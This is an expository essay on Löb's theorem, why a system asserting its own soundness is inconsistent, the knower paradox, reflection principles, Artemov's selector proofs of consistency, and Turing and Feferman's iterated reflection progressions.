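The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* introduces the proof with an argument that Santa Claus exists, based on the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose the sentence is true. Then what it states holds, and since its condition is met, Santa Claus exists. We have shown that if the sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists. That is what the sentence states, so it is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

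This is Curry's paradox, and it works for any conclusion. It does not arise in arithmetic because, by Tarski's theorem, L cannot define "true". But L can define "provable", so the diagonal lemma yields a sentence ψ equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". The Santa Claus argument also relied on inferring what a sentence states from the sentence being true. For provability, the corresponding step is from □φ to φ, which Löb's theorem takes as its hypothesis.

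Suppose, then, that M proves □φ → φ. M proves each of these lines:

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), by necessitation from the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by applying the second derivability condition twice to line 2.
4. □ψ → □□ψ, by the third derivability condition.
5. □ψ → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □φ → φ, by hypothesis.
7. □ψ → φ, from lines 5 and 6.
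8. ψ, from lines 1 and 7.
9. □ψ, by necessitation from line 8.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The first five lines do not use the hypothesis. They show that any M proves "if ψ has a proof, then so does φ", even when φ is absurd. The hypothesis lets us replace "φ has a proof" in line 5 with φ, which gives "if ψ has a proof, then φ". This statement is equivalent to ψ, so M proves ψ, and φ follows.

Now let M be Self-L and let φ be 2 + 2 = 5. Self-L has the axiom □(2 + 2 = 5) → 2 + 2 = 5, so line 6 holds and line 10 is 2 + 2 = 5. Since Self-L has an axiom of this form for every sentence, it proves every sentence.

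L+1 contains a similar-looking axiom, □_L(2 + 2 = 5) → 2 + 2 = 5, but Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem requires a system to prove the implication for provability in that same system, and here L+1 proves it for provability in L. This axiom amounts only to Con(L).

Löb's theorem also follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose M proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to M as an axiom. The resulting system proves ¬□φ, the statement that M does not prove φ. M fails to prove φ exactly when M + ¬φ is consistent, so M + ¬φ has proved its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, M + ¬φ is therefore inconsistent, which means that M proves φ.

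The reverse implication also holds. If M proves Con(M), it proves □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem it proves 0 = 1.

### Henkin's question and the axiom A

Löb proved his theorem to answer a question that Leon Henkin had asked in 1952. Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability. Henkin asked about a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability:

L proves H ↔ □_L H.

A consistent L cannot prove Gödel's sentence, but L does prove H, by Löb's theorem. The right-to-left half of the equivalence is □_L H → H, and since L proves this, it also proves H. Without the theorem this is hard to see, because □_L H and H are both true if L proves H and both false if it does not. Both possibilities look coherent, much as "this sentence is true" can be true or false without contradiction.

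This decides the fate of A, the axiom equivalent to "L + A is consistent". L + A is consistent exactly when L does not refute A, and L can prove this fact, so L proves A ↔ ¬□_L ¬A. Negating both sides gives

L proves ¬A ↔ □_L ¬A.

¬A is therefore a Henkin sentence, and L proves it. So L refutes A, and L + A is inconsistent. A is also false, because it states that L + A is consistent.

A is only the statement that L + A is consistent, and consistency is the weakest of the soundness statements, yet adding A to L still leads to a contradiction. Adding Con(L) to a sound L is safe because Con(L) is about L, not L + Con(L).

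An axiom that states inconsistency behaves differently. Let N be equivalent to "L + N is inconsistent", that is, to □_L ¬N. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* shows that, for PA, N is equivalent to the statement that PA is inconsistent. We can carry out the reasoning in L. If L is inconsistent, it proves everything, including ¬N, so □_L ¬N holds and N follows. Conversely, suppose N, so that L proves ¬N. Since □_L ¬N is a Σ1 sentence, L proves it and therefore also proves N, which makes L inconsistent.

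So L + N has the same theorems as L + ¬Con(L), which is consistent by the second incompleteness theorem. Adding N ("L plus this axiom is inconsistent") to L therefore produces no contradiction, even though N is false. A ("L plus this axiom is consistent") is also false, but L can refute it, so adding A does produce a contradiction.

### Where the argument for L+1 breaks down

If L is sound, the axioms of L+1 are true, and we can check this one axiom at a time. Whether □_L φ → φ is true depends on φ and on what L proves, and adding new axioms to form L+1 changes neither. For Self-L, the same check is circular. If Self-L proves φ, we can conclude that φ is true only if we already know that Self-L is sound, which is what we were trying to establish.

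Induction on the length of proofs does not remove this circularity. Suppose every theorem of Self-L with a proof of fewer than n lines is true, and consider a proof with n lines. Logical rules preserve truth, so only the axioms □_Self-L φ → φ could introduce a falsehood. Such an axiom is true if φ has no proof. If φ does have a proof, that proof may be much longer than n lines and may use the very axiom we are checking, so we can't use the assumption about shorter proofs to show that φ is true. The induction already fails at n = 1, because citing an axiom is a one-line proof.

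The seven-line proof shows that Self-L is inconsistent. Without the proof, Self-L could seem either sound or inconsistent, because each possibility supports itself, as with Henkin's sentence. If Self-L is sound, all its axioms are true, and if all its axioms are true, it is sound. If it is inconsistent, some of its axioms are false, and false axioms can lead to inconsistency. The soundness of L is compatible with both possibilities.

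Once we know that Self-L proves everything, we can say exactly what each new axiom contributes. For any sentence φ, □_Self-L φ is a true Σ1 sentence, because some number codes a proof of φ in Self-L. L can verify every true Σ1 sentence by calculation, so L proves □_Self-L φ. It follows that

L proves (□_Self-L φ → φ) ↔ φ.

Adding the axiom for φ therefore has the same effect as adding φ. The axiom for 2 + 2 = 4 is true and harmless, but the axiom for 2 + 2 = 5 is false, and L refutes it. Adding the full list amounts to adding every sentence of arithmetic and its negation. Each axiom has a definite truth value, so none is paradoxical in the way the liar sentence is.

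### Montague's theorem and the knower paradox

The seven-line proof doesn't depend on what the box means. It needs a predicate that applies to codes of sentences, the diagonal lemma, factivity and necessitation. Richard Montague published the general result in 1963. Let K be a new predicate symbol, and add to PA

- the axiom K(⌜φ⌝) → φ for each sentence φ, including sentences that contain K, and
- the rule that whenever the theory proves φ, it also proves K(⌜φ⌝).

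The resulting theory is inconsistent. To prove this, replace □ by K in the seven lines.

K might stand for "is known", "is necessary" or "is true". *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics* (2014) observes that Montague's theorem generalises Tarski's when K is read as "is true". If a theory proves True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ for every φ, one direction of the equivalence is factivity, and the other takes us from any theorem φ to True(⌜φ⌝). But K need not be a truth predicate to satisfy Montague's conditions. They do not require every truth to have the property K, so accepting that some truths are unknown does not avoid the contradiction.

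David Kaplan and Montague had found a closely related result, the knower paradox, in 1960. They reached it from the surprise test puzzle, in which a teacher announces a test for next week on a day that the students will not know beforehand. *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics* describes the knower paradox as the version with zero days, which leaves only a self-referential sentence about what someone knows. Instead of the necessitation rule, Kaplan and Montague assumed that the knower knows each instance of factivity, written K(K(φ) → φ) without the code brackets, and also knows whatever follows in arithmetic from something it knows.

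Let γ be a sentence equivalent to ¬K(γ). The first five lines of the short proof show that γ follows from K(γ) → γ by arithmetic and logic. The knower knows K(γ) → γ, so it knows γ, that is, K(γ). But factivity and the equivalence together give ¬K(γ), a contradiction.

According to *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023), the paradox rests on the assumption that the knower knows factivity, the principle that whatever it knows is true. This assumption is hard to see in many presentations because they list only factivity and then adopt necessitation, which makes each instance of factivity known. The paper also shows that weakening the knowledge of factivity, while keeping factivity itself, is one way to restore consistency.

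L+1 proves □_L φ → φ for every φ, which means it proves that provability in L is factive. By Löb's theorem, L itself proves □_L φ → φ only if it proves φ, so □_L(□_L φ → φ) is false for every φ that L does not prove. If provability in L plays the role of knowledge in the knower paradox, then knowledge is factive, but its factivity is not known in general. Self-L differs from L+1 because it proves that provability in Self-L itself is factive.

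People can believe falsehoods, so factivity fails for belief, but a believer can still believe that its own beliefs are true. In 1980 Richmond Thomason showed that this is enough to make an idealised believer inconsistent. Some sentence γ is equivalent to ¬B(γ), where B stands for belief, and a believer who accepts some elementary arithmetic believes this equivalence. If it also believes B(γ) → γ, and believes the logical consequences of its beliefs, it believes both γ and ¬B(γ). If, whenever it believes something, it also believes that it believes it, then it believes B(γ) as well as ¬B(γ), so its beliefs are inconsistent.

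The abstract of *A theorem concerning syntactical treatments of nonidealized belief* reports a similar result for believers who do not draw every logical consequence, but it also notes technical mistakes in how the paper states its main theorem and lemmas, so Thomason's version is safer to rely on.

All these results need self-reference as well as factivity and necessitation. The standard modal system S4 contains factivity, necessitation and counterparts of the other two derivability conditions, yet it is consistent, since reading □φ as simply φ makes all its axioms true. Its box is an operator that attaches directly to a sentence, and its language has no codes or names for sentences, so nothing in S4 guarantees a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. Once the box becomes a predicate of codes, the diagonal lemma supplies such a sentence. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) remarks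 that contradictions then come extremely easily, usually from a tiny fragment of S4.

Provability in L has to be treated as a predicate, because □_L is a formula of arithmetic about code numbers, and the diagonal lemma therefore applies to it. Many philosophers have concluded that we should treat necessity and knowledge as operators rather than predicates, but *Montague's Theorem and Modal Logic* argues that this conclusion depends on a further assumption that we need not accept.

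The system GL, the modal logic of provability, also captures the effect of the lemma without mentioning it, through the axiom □(□φ → φ) → □φ, which is Löb's theorem expressed inside the theory. Adding factivity to GL leads to a contradiction. Factivity gives □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and necessitation then gives □(□(0 = 1) → 0 = 1). From this, Löb's axiom gives □(0 = 1), and factivity gives 0 = 1.

### Can a system "assert its own soundness"?

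In *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, Yudkowsky wrote that "a mathematical system cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent". Commenters objected to the wording, and in 2023 a forum reader asked why anyone should think that Löb's theorem shows this. Becoming inconsistent merely by asserting soundness sounds much worse than being unable to prove it.

The forum post *Löb's theorem simply shows that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness* defends the weaker reading in its title. The title is correct, but the two readings are closer than they look, because a formal system asserts a sentence only by having it as a theorem, and every axiom is a theorem with a one-line proof. Suppose a system has □φ → φ as a theorem for every φ, where □ means provability in that same system. Then the seven-line proof works, whether those theorems were derived from other axioms or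 added as axioms.

The confusion comes from the words "its own", which do not fit L+1, since its added axioms concern only L. Three separate claims are at issue:

| Claim | When it holds |
|---|---|
| L does not prove □_L φ → φ for every φ | for every L, since L is consistent by definition |
| L+1, which adds □_L φ → φ for every φ, is consistent | whenever L is Σ1-sound, and for some other L |
| Self-L, which adds □_Self-L φ → φ for every φ, is inconsistent | for every L |

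Yudkowsky's sentence is true if "its own soundness" means the soundness of the system that contains the assertion, but false if it means the soundness of the original L, since adding "L is sound" to a sound L produces a consistent system. The word "becoming" is slightly misleading because Self-L is a different theory from L, and its inconsistency is no evidence against L.

The *Cartoon Guide* also poses a puzzle whose solution depends on the difference between proving a soundness claim and assuming one. The deduction theorem states that if a system can derive F from the extra assumption H, then it can prove H → F without that assumption. Löb's theorem seems to lead from □φ → φ to φ, so the deduction theorem seems to give (□φ → φ) → φ. By elementary logic, this implies ¬□φ → φ. Every sentence without a proof would then be true, including 2 = 1.

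The mistake is applying necessitation to an assumption. Löb's proof uses necessitation to get from ψ on line 8 to □ψ on line 9, which is valid only if ψ is a theorem of M. When □φ → φ is merely an assumption, ψ follows from that assumption, but M may not prove ψ. M does prove □(□φ → φ) → □φ, but the antecedent here is that M *proves* □φ → φ.

An attempted proof in the comments on the forum post that consistency implies soundness makes the same mistake. The argument assumes that φ is provable but false, then infers from the falsity of φ that ¬φ is also provable, which would make the system inconsistent. Necessitation doesn't permit that inference, because ¬φ may be true without being a theorem. The conclusion is also false, since PA plus ¬Con(PA) is consistent but unsound.

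## How far can a system trust its own proofs without a new axiom?

By Löb's theorem, L proves □_L φ → φ only when it already proves φ. But L always proves a version of this implication that names a particular proof. For every number n and every sentence φ,

L proves Prf_L(n, ⌜φ⌝) → φ.

For each sentence φ and each specific number n, L proves Prf_L(n, ⌜φ⌝) → φ without a new axiom. If n codes a proof of φ, then L proves φ, and the implication follows. If n does not, then L refutes Prf_L(n, ⌜φ⌝) by calculation, which also gives the implication. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, credits Gödel with first noticing this. *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic* (2014) calls it explicit reflection and shows that it is strictly weaker than local reflection.

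The local reflection axiom □_L φ → φ is equivalent to "for every x, if x codes a proof of φ, then φ". L proves the instance for each particular number, but it does not in general prove the universal statement.

### Inferring φ from a proof that φ is provable

Sometimes we can prove that φ has a proof without writing that proof down. It would then be convenient to have this rule:

from □_L φ, infer φ.

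If L is Σ1-sound, adding the rule to L produces no new theorems. In any derivation that uses the rule, the first use infers some φ from □_L φ. The steps before it use only L, so L proves □_L φ. Because L is Σ1-sound, □_L φ is true, which means L also proves φ. Replacing that use of the rule with L's proof of φ leaves a derivation with one fewer use, and repeating this removes them all.

If L is Σ1-sound, the rule "from □_L φ, infer φ" adds no theorems, but the axiom □_L φ → φ does, because we can use it without having proved □_L φ. For example, when φ is 0 = 1, the axiom's contrapositive gives Con(L), which we can't get from the rule because a rule has no contrapositive. Without Σ1-soundness, the rule can make a consistent system inconsistent. PA plus ¬Con(PA) proves its own inconsistency, so adding the rule lets us derive 0 = 1.

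A Σ1-sound L cannot prove that the rule is harmless. If it could, it would prove that if L proves □_L(0 = 1), then L proves 0 = 1. In symbols, L would prove □_L □_L(0 = 1) → □_L(0 = 1). By Löb's theorem, L would then prove □_L(0 = 1), a false Σ1 sentence, so L would not be Σ1-sound.

It also matters that the rule applies to proofs in L and not to proofs that use the rule itself. Let R be L with the rule "from □_R φ, infer φ", where □_R means provability in R. R proves □_R □_R φ → □_R φ for every φ, because adding one line to a proof of □_R φ gives a proof of φ. Löb's theorem also holds for R, so R proves □_R φ. The rule then gives φ for every φ, so R is inconsistent, just as the axioms of Self-L are.

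### How much the rule shortens proofs

The rule that infers φ from □_PA φ adds no theorems to PA, but it can make proofs shorter. Visser and Zoethout (2018), in *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle*, call it Parikh's rule, after Rohit Parikh, who studied its effect on proof length in *Existence and feasibility in arithmetic* (1971). Buss states the result in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*. For every primitive recursive function g, PA has a theorem φ whose shortest proof is longer than g(m), where m is the length of the shortest proof of □_PA φ. The primitive recursive functions, which simple loops can compute, include exponentials, towers of exponentials and much faster-growing functions.

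Solovay (2007), in *Reflection Principles and Proof Speed-up*, gives an example. Let J(0) = 0 and J(n+1) = 2^J(n). J(5) is 65,536, and J(6) has 19,729 digits. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence Φ equivalent to "Φ has no proof in PA with a code below J(1000)".

1. PA has a short proof of □_PA Φ. Either Φ has a proof with a code below J(1000) or it does not. If it does, Φ is provable. If it does not, PA can check every number below J(1000) and so prove Φ. Solovay estimates that the code of this whole argument, written out in PA, is below J(10).
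2. PA has no short proof of Φ. If Φ had a proof with a code below J(1000), PA could verify that fact and so refute Φ, which would make PA inconsistent.

PA proves Φ, but every proof of Φ in PA has a code of at least J(1000). With the rule, we only need the short proof of □_PA Φ and one more line.

Solovay's general bound is stronger than Parikh's. For any computable function f that PA proves total, PA has a theorem Φ whose smallest proof code is greater than f(m), where m is the smallest code of a proof of □_PA Φ.

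This bound also limits what PA can prove about removing the rule. Given a proof of □_PA φ, a program can search for a proof of φ, and the search always succeeds because PA is Σ1-sound. But PA does not prove that it always succeeds. If it did, we could take f to be the function this program computes, and n would have to be greater than itself.

### Every finite part of PA is consistent

PA has infinitely many axioms, but any one proof uses only finitely many of them. Andrzej Mostowski showed that for every finite set F of PA's axioms,

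PA proves Con(F).

Logicians call this property reflexivity. The proof uses the earlier truth definitions, each of which covers formulas up to a fixed complexity. We want to show within PA that every line of a proof from F is true, so that no such proof ends in 0 = 1. A single truth definition must cover every proof from F, however complex its lemmas, so we first remove the lemmas by cut elimination. PA can prove that any derivation of 0 = 1 from F can be turned into one that contains only 0 = 1 and parts of the axioms in F. A single truth definition covers all of those formulas, so PA can then prove by induction on the number of lines that every line is true.

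The same method shows that PA proves □_F φ → φ for every sentence φ. So PA proves full local reflection for each finite part of itself, including whichever part a given proof uses.

Therefore, no finite set of PA's axioms implies all the others. If a finite set F did, it would prove Con(F), which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. Likewise, a consistent L with finitely many axioms cannot be reflexive, because L is one of its own finite parts and would have to prove Con(L).

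It is tempting to go one step further. Any contradiction in PA would already be a contradiction in some finite part, PA proves each finite part consistent, and so PA should prove itself consistent. The missing step is the one from each to all. Let IΣ_n be PA with induction restricted to Σn formulas. The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck pointed out, in a 2019 mailing-list message to which Artemov (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, replied, that PA proves

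"for every n, PA proves Con(IΣ_n)"

but, if it is consistent, does not prove

"for every n, Con(IΣ_n)".

The second statement is equivalent to Con(PA). PA proves each Con(IΣ_n) separately, and the proofs need induction for more complex formulas as n increases.

### No particular number codes a contradiction

A simpler example has the same structure. PA proves

"for every n, PA proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1".

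Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, gives an argument that can be carried out within PA. It shows that, for every n, PA proves the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1." If n does not code such a proof, PA can verify this by calculation. If n does code one, then PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including that sentence.

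PA proves the statement "for every n, PA proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". Without the words "PA proves that", the statement is Con(PA), which PA does not prove if it is consistent. Uniform reflection would justify deleting those words. Even as a rule, which would let us infer "φ(n) for every n" once we have proved "for every n, PA proves φ(n)", it would give Con(PA) immediately. The rule for single sentences, by contrast, adds nothing to PA. This difference matters for a machine that may act only on a general statement it has proved.

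We learn little from the theorem, because the second half of the argument handles the case where PA is inconsistent by using the inconsistency. Heck observed that IΣ_1 therefore proves the corresponding statement about PA + 0 = 1, an obviously inconsistent theory.

### Feferman's definition of provability

In 1960 Solomon Feferman found a different way to define the axioms of PA. On his definition, a sentence counts as an axiom if it is an axiom of PA and all the axioms of PA with codes no larger than its own are consistent together. Since PA is consistent, every axiom of PA meets this condition, so the definition picks out exactly the usual axioms. By reflexivity, PA can also prove of each particular axiom that it meets the condition.

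Let Con*(PA) be the statement that no contradiction follows from the axioms in Feferman's sense. PA proves Con*(PA), by the following argument:

1. Suppose PA is consistent. Then Feferman's axioms are all the axioms of PA, and they are consistent.
2. Suppose PA is inconsistent. Then, going through the axioms in order of their codes, there is a first one at which they become inconsistent. That axiom and all later ones fail the test. Only the earlier ones remain, and they are consistent.

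This does not conflict with the second incompleteness theorem, which does not apply to provability in Feferman's sense because that notion satisfies the first two derivability conditions but not the third. Deciding whether a sentence passes Feferman's test requires knowing that a set of axioms is consistent, and no finite calculation establishes this in general.

Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, gives a cruder example of the same strategy. If we define "provable*" as "provable and not the sentence 0 = 1", then 0 = 1 is trivially not provable*. Grobner notes that philosophers, especially Michael Detlefsen, have debated whether the derivability conditions are part of the notion of provability or only one convenient way to formalise it.

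Con*(PA) does not help someone who doubts PA. The two-case argument is valid whether or not PA is consistent, so Con*(PA) would be true even if PA were inconsistent. To get from Con*(PA) to Con(PA), we would have to know that Feferman's definition includes all of PA's axioms. PA cannot prove this, because together with Con*(PA) it would imply Con(PA).

### Artemov's proposal

Since 2019 the logician Sergei Artemov has argued that PA does prove its own consistency. He keeps the usual definition of provability and changes the form of the claim. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, begins with Hilbert, for whom consistency was a claim about actual finite derivations, and so about the codes 0, 1, 2 and so on. Con(PA), however, fails in some nonstandard models of PA, where an infinite element that codes no real derivation satisfies the formula for "x codes a proof of 0 = 1". Artemov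 concludes that Con(PA) is stronger than the claim that PA is consistent. He thinks the faithful version is an infinite series of sentences:

"0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", and so on.

PA proves each of these sentences by calculation. To count the series as proved, Artemov also requires what he calls a selector proof, which consists of a primitive recursive function s and a proof in PA that, for every n, s(n) codes a proof of the nth sentence. He points out that mathematicians already work this way. To show that PA proves complete induction, for example, a textbook gives a recipe that turns any formula into a proof of complete induction for that formula.

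The recipe for consistency starts with a derivation d and uses a truth definition that covers formulas up to the complexity of the most complex formula in d. It can be proved that the axioms in d are true by this definition and that the rules of inference preserve truth. Every line of d is then true, and 0 = 1 is not, so d does not end in 0 = 1. The proof of reflexivity needed one truth definition for all derivations from F. Here the truth definition can depend on d, so the recipe does not need one for the whole language.

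Artemov accepts Gödel's theorem but thinks it rules out less than people suppose. If all the proofs s(n) used axioms from one finite part of PA, PA would prove Con(PA), because PA proves reflection for each of its finite parts. Gödel's theorem therefore rules out selector proofs of that kind. Artemov's own selector proof needs more and more induction as the derivations become more complex. The survey *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) accepts his argument and concludes that it vindicates Hilbert's programme to some extent.

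Heck objected that what PA proves here is too weak. The formal part of a selector proof of consistency implies only that, for every n, PA proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1, and the corresponding statement holds for inconsistent theories too. Artemov replied that Heck had criticised a notion that Artemov himself had rejected. His 2026 paper describes a selector based on the two-case argument above, which uses a contradiction to "prove" that there isn't one, but he does not accept it as a consistency proof. He requires the selector to come from a genuine mathematical argument for consistency, as the one based on truth definitions does. He adds that the usual view also depends on an informal judgement, since logicians reject Rosser's consistency formula even though PA proves it.

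That comparison is fair up to a point. In Rosser's case the judgement is about what a formula means, and once we have chosen Con(PA) to express consistency, any proof of it is enough. Artemov's two selectors prove the same series of sentences, yet only one of them counts as a proof of consistency. So the evidence for consistency comes from the informal argument about truth, and what PA proves about the selector adds little to it.

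Gadsby makes the point about strength precise. For any property F that a calculation can check, PA has a selector proof of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on exactly when

PA proves Con(PA) → ∀x F(x).

If F(x) is "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1", the condition becomes Con(PA) → Con(PA), a tautology. But PA has no selector proof that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, as Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire each noticed, because PA + Con(PA) would then prove its own consistency. PA does have a selector proof of the Paris–Harrington theorem, the best-known combinatorial theorem that PA does not prove in the ordinary sense. By Artemov's standard, PA would therefore also prove this theorem, as a series. Gadsby studies selector proofs as a mathematical tool and takes no position on whether Artemov is right about consistency.

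Artemov's case against Con(PA) relies on nonstandard models. Heck (2019), in the mailing-list message *Forward*, asked what it could mean to interpret Con(PA) in any way other than the standard one. Under the standard interpretation, "for every x" covers only the natural numbers, and Con(PA) is true exactly when no derivation in PA ends in 0 = 1. Nonstandard models reinterpret every general statement of arithmetic in the same way. If they show that Con(PA) is too strong to express consistency, they also show that the usual formal version of Goldbach's conjecture is too strong to express the conjecture.

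Grobner extends Artemov's construction to ZF and many other theories, but he does not think it challenges Gödel's theorem. He places selector proofs just below uniform reflection, since they provide a proof for each derivation without a general step from provability to truth. Artemov believes his result removes a supposed logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves. But for a given derivation, a selector gives a proof that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1, which we can check by reading the derivation's last line. We want a consistency proof to rule out a contradiction in all the derivations that nobody has written down, and for those PA still proves only that each case is provable.

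## Can the step from L to "L is sound" be repeated without end?

If L is sound, then L+1 is sound, and the same argument applies to L+1. Adding the axioms □_{L+1} φ → φ gives L+2, adding the reflection axioms for L+2 gives L+3, and so on. Each new system proves the consistency of the one before it, so it is strictly stronger. It is enough for L to be Σ1-sound, because L+1 is then Σ1-sound too.

Alan Turing studied such sequences in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). In a passage that Halbach quotes, Turing collects the theorems of all the finite stages into a single system, L_ω.

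### What L_ω proves about itself

L_ω has the axioms of L, L+1, L+2 and every later finite stage. For each n, it proves □_{L+n} φ → φ for every φ, since these are axioms of the next stage. A proof in L_ω is finite, so it uses axioms from only finitely many stages and is already a proof in the last of them. L_ω is therefore sound if L is.

L_ω proves that each finite stage is sound, but it does not prove its own soundness. Like PA with its finite parts, it proves Con(L+n) separately for each n but not the single sentence "for every n, L+n is consistent", which would imply Con(L_ω).

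So we can add the axioms □_{L_ω} φ → φ to get L_{ω+1}, then continue to L_{ω+2} and eventually to L_{ω·2}, the union of all the earlier stages. Further stages correspond to ω², ω^ω, ε0 and beyond. The new axioms always assert the soundness of an earlier stage, so the contradiction in Self-L doesn't arise. However, no stage proves its own soundness, and Self-L is not the limit of this sequence.

### Why the description of a stage matters

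The reflection axioms for L_ω use a formula for provability in L_ω, and that formula must refer to a program that lists the system's axioms. Many programs produce the same list, and the choice between them can change what the reflection axioms prove, even when the system is just PA.

Take a Π1 sentence φ, such as Goldbach's conjecture. Define PA* by counting the sentence with code x as an axiom if it is an axiom of PA, or if some number no greater than x is a counterexample to φ. If φ is true, PA* has the same axioms as PA. But PA proves Con(PA*) → φ, because a counterexample would make every sentence with a large enough code an axiom, including contradictions. PA plus Con(PA*) therefore proves φ. We can recognise Con(PA*) as a statement about the consistency of PA only if we already know φ.

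Stephen Kleene's system of ordinal notations, called O, restricts how we may describe the stages. It uses numbers as names for ordinals:

- 1 is the notation for 0.
- If a is a notation for α, then 2^a is a notation for α + 1.
- If program e, on inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, outputs notations for larger and larger ordinals, each built up from the one before, then 3·5^e is a notation for their limit.

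L_a is the system with notation a. L_1 is L, the system for 2^a is L_a plus the reflection axioms for L_a, and the system for 3·5^e is the union of the systems whose notations program e outputs.

Each finite number has only one notation, so a trick like PA* cannot work at the finite stages. But ω has infinitely many notations, because infinitely many programs output the notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) explain in *Feferman's completeness theorem* that, from ω + 1 onwards, the theorems of a stage depend on the notation as well as on the ordinal.

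### Turing's completeness theorem

Turing proved that for every true Π1 sentence φ, some notation a for ω + 1 gives a system L_a that proves φ. His construction puts a test of φ inside the program for ω.

1. On input n, program e checks whether any of the numbers 0 to n is a counterexample to φ. If none is, e outputs the notation for n. Otherwise it outputs 2^b, where b is 3·5^e. The program can refer to its own code by the recursion theorem.
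2. Let a be 2^b. If φ is true, e outputs the notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on, so b is a notation for ω and a is a notation for ω + 1.
3. If φ is false, e eventually outputs a. L_b then contains every axiom of L_a, including the axioms □_{L_b} ψ → ψ. These are soundness axioms for L_b itself, so L_b is inconsistent for the same reason as Self-L. This argument is simple enough to carry out in L, so L proves ¬φ → ¬Con(L_b).
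4. L_a has the reflection axioms for L_b, so it proves Con(L_b) and therefore φ.

The recipe works for any Π1 sentence, true or false. We could write down the number a for Goldbach's conjecture today, and L_a would prove the conjecture. If the conjecture is true and L is sound, L_a is a sound system at stage ω + 1 of the progression from L. If the conjecture is false, a is not a notation for any ordinal, and L_a proves the conjecture only because it proves every sentence. We would have to settle the conjecture to know which case holds.

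No single notation works for all true Π1 sentences, because no consistent system with a computable list of axioms proves them all.

### Feferman's completeness theorem

Turing conjectured that repeated local reflection would prove every true sentence of arithmetic, given suitable notations. Solomon Feferman refuted this in 1962. His theorem mentioned earlier shows that everything L+1 proves follows from L and some true Π1 sentences. The same argument works at every later stage, so repeated local reflection over PA proves only what follows from PA plus all true Π1 sentences. That theory does not prove the Paris–Harrington theorem, for example.

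The conjecture is correct if uniform reflection replaces local reflection. Feferman's completeness theorem is that for every true sentence φ of arithmetic, some notation gives an iteration of uniform reflection over PA that proves φ. His proof was technically difficult. According to *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021), he used iterated reflection to simulate the ω-rule, an infinitary rule that infers "φ(n) for every n" from the premises φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on.

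Pakhomov and colleagues give a much shorter proof, using computable orderings directly in place of Kleene's notations. It has three steps:

1. Turn φ into an ordering. If φ is false, some infinite list of numbers supplies all the examples needed to refute it. A program can build a tree of finite attempts at such a list, abandoning an attempt when a calculation shows that it fails. Then φ is true exactly when the tree has no infinite branch. Arrange the attempts in a line so that each comes after all its extensions. An infinite branch is then an infinite descending sequence, so φ is true exactly when this line is a well-ordering, meaning that it has no infinite descending sequence.
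2. Derive φ from induction along the ordering. If φ were false, an arithmetical formula would define an infinite descending sequence, and induction rules this out. PA plus induction along the ordering therefore proves φ.
3. Derive the induction from reflection. Suppose PA proves that the system at position b proves induction up to each position below b. Uniform reflection for that system then gives induction up to b, just as it gives induction up to ε0 from the separate proofs in PA.

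The third step uses Löb's theorem to avoid assuming the induction it is meant to establish. PA proves that if the general claim about all positions is provable in PA, then the claim holds. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves the claim itself, without assuming that the ordering is a well-ordering.

As in Turing's theorem, the difficult part is now choosing the ordering, because knowing that it is a well-ordering amounts to knowing that φ is true. Franzén, whose 2004 analysis the same paper quotes, called the theorem "a dramatic illustration of the role of intensionality in logic". "Intensionality" here means dependence on how we describe a theory as well as on which axioms it has.

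Feferman's construction needed ordinals up to ω^(ω^(ω+1)). Pakhomov and colleagues found much smaller bounds, which depend on how many times "for every" and "there is" alternate in φ. A Π_{2n+1} sentence starts with "for every" and has 2n + 1 alternating blocks of these phrases. If it is true, it can be proved along some computable ordering of type ω^n + 1. For example, if the twin prime conjecture is true, that for every n there is a larger pair of primes differing by 2, it can be proved along an ordering of type ω + 1. But for each n ≥ 1, some true Π_{2n} sentence is unprovable along any computable ordering of type ω^n or less. With Kleene's notations, ordinals below ω^ω are enough to prove all true sentences, and no smaller bound works.

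For Π1 sentences, an ordering with only one element is enough. The resulting system is PA plus uniform reflection for PA under an unusual description, which is essentially the PA* trick. So if we allow every description, the number of reflection steps doesn't measure how hard a theorem is to prove. Pakhomov and colleagues add that the number does indicate a theory's strength when we use natural notations.

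Feferman showed that the notations can be chosen once and for all so that repeated uniform reflection proves every truth of arithmetic. Such a choice is a path through O, which gives compatible notations to longer and longer ordinals. But *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the arithmetical truths themselves, and that Feferman stressed how little his result helps us know those truths.

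### Using only stages already proved well-ordered

A natural remedy is to allow a new stage only if an earlier stage has proved that the new stage's ordering is a well-ordering. Logicians call a progression restricted in this way autonomous. The restriction blocks Turing's trick, because PA proves that if φ is false, his notation for φ contains a loop. A proof that the notation is well-ordered would therefore already give a proof of φ.

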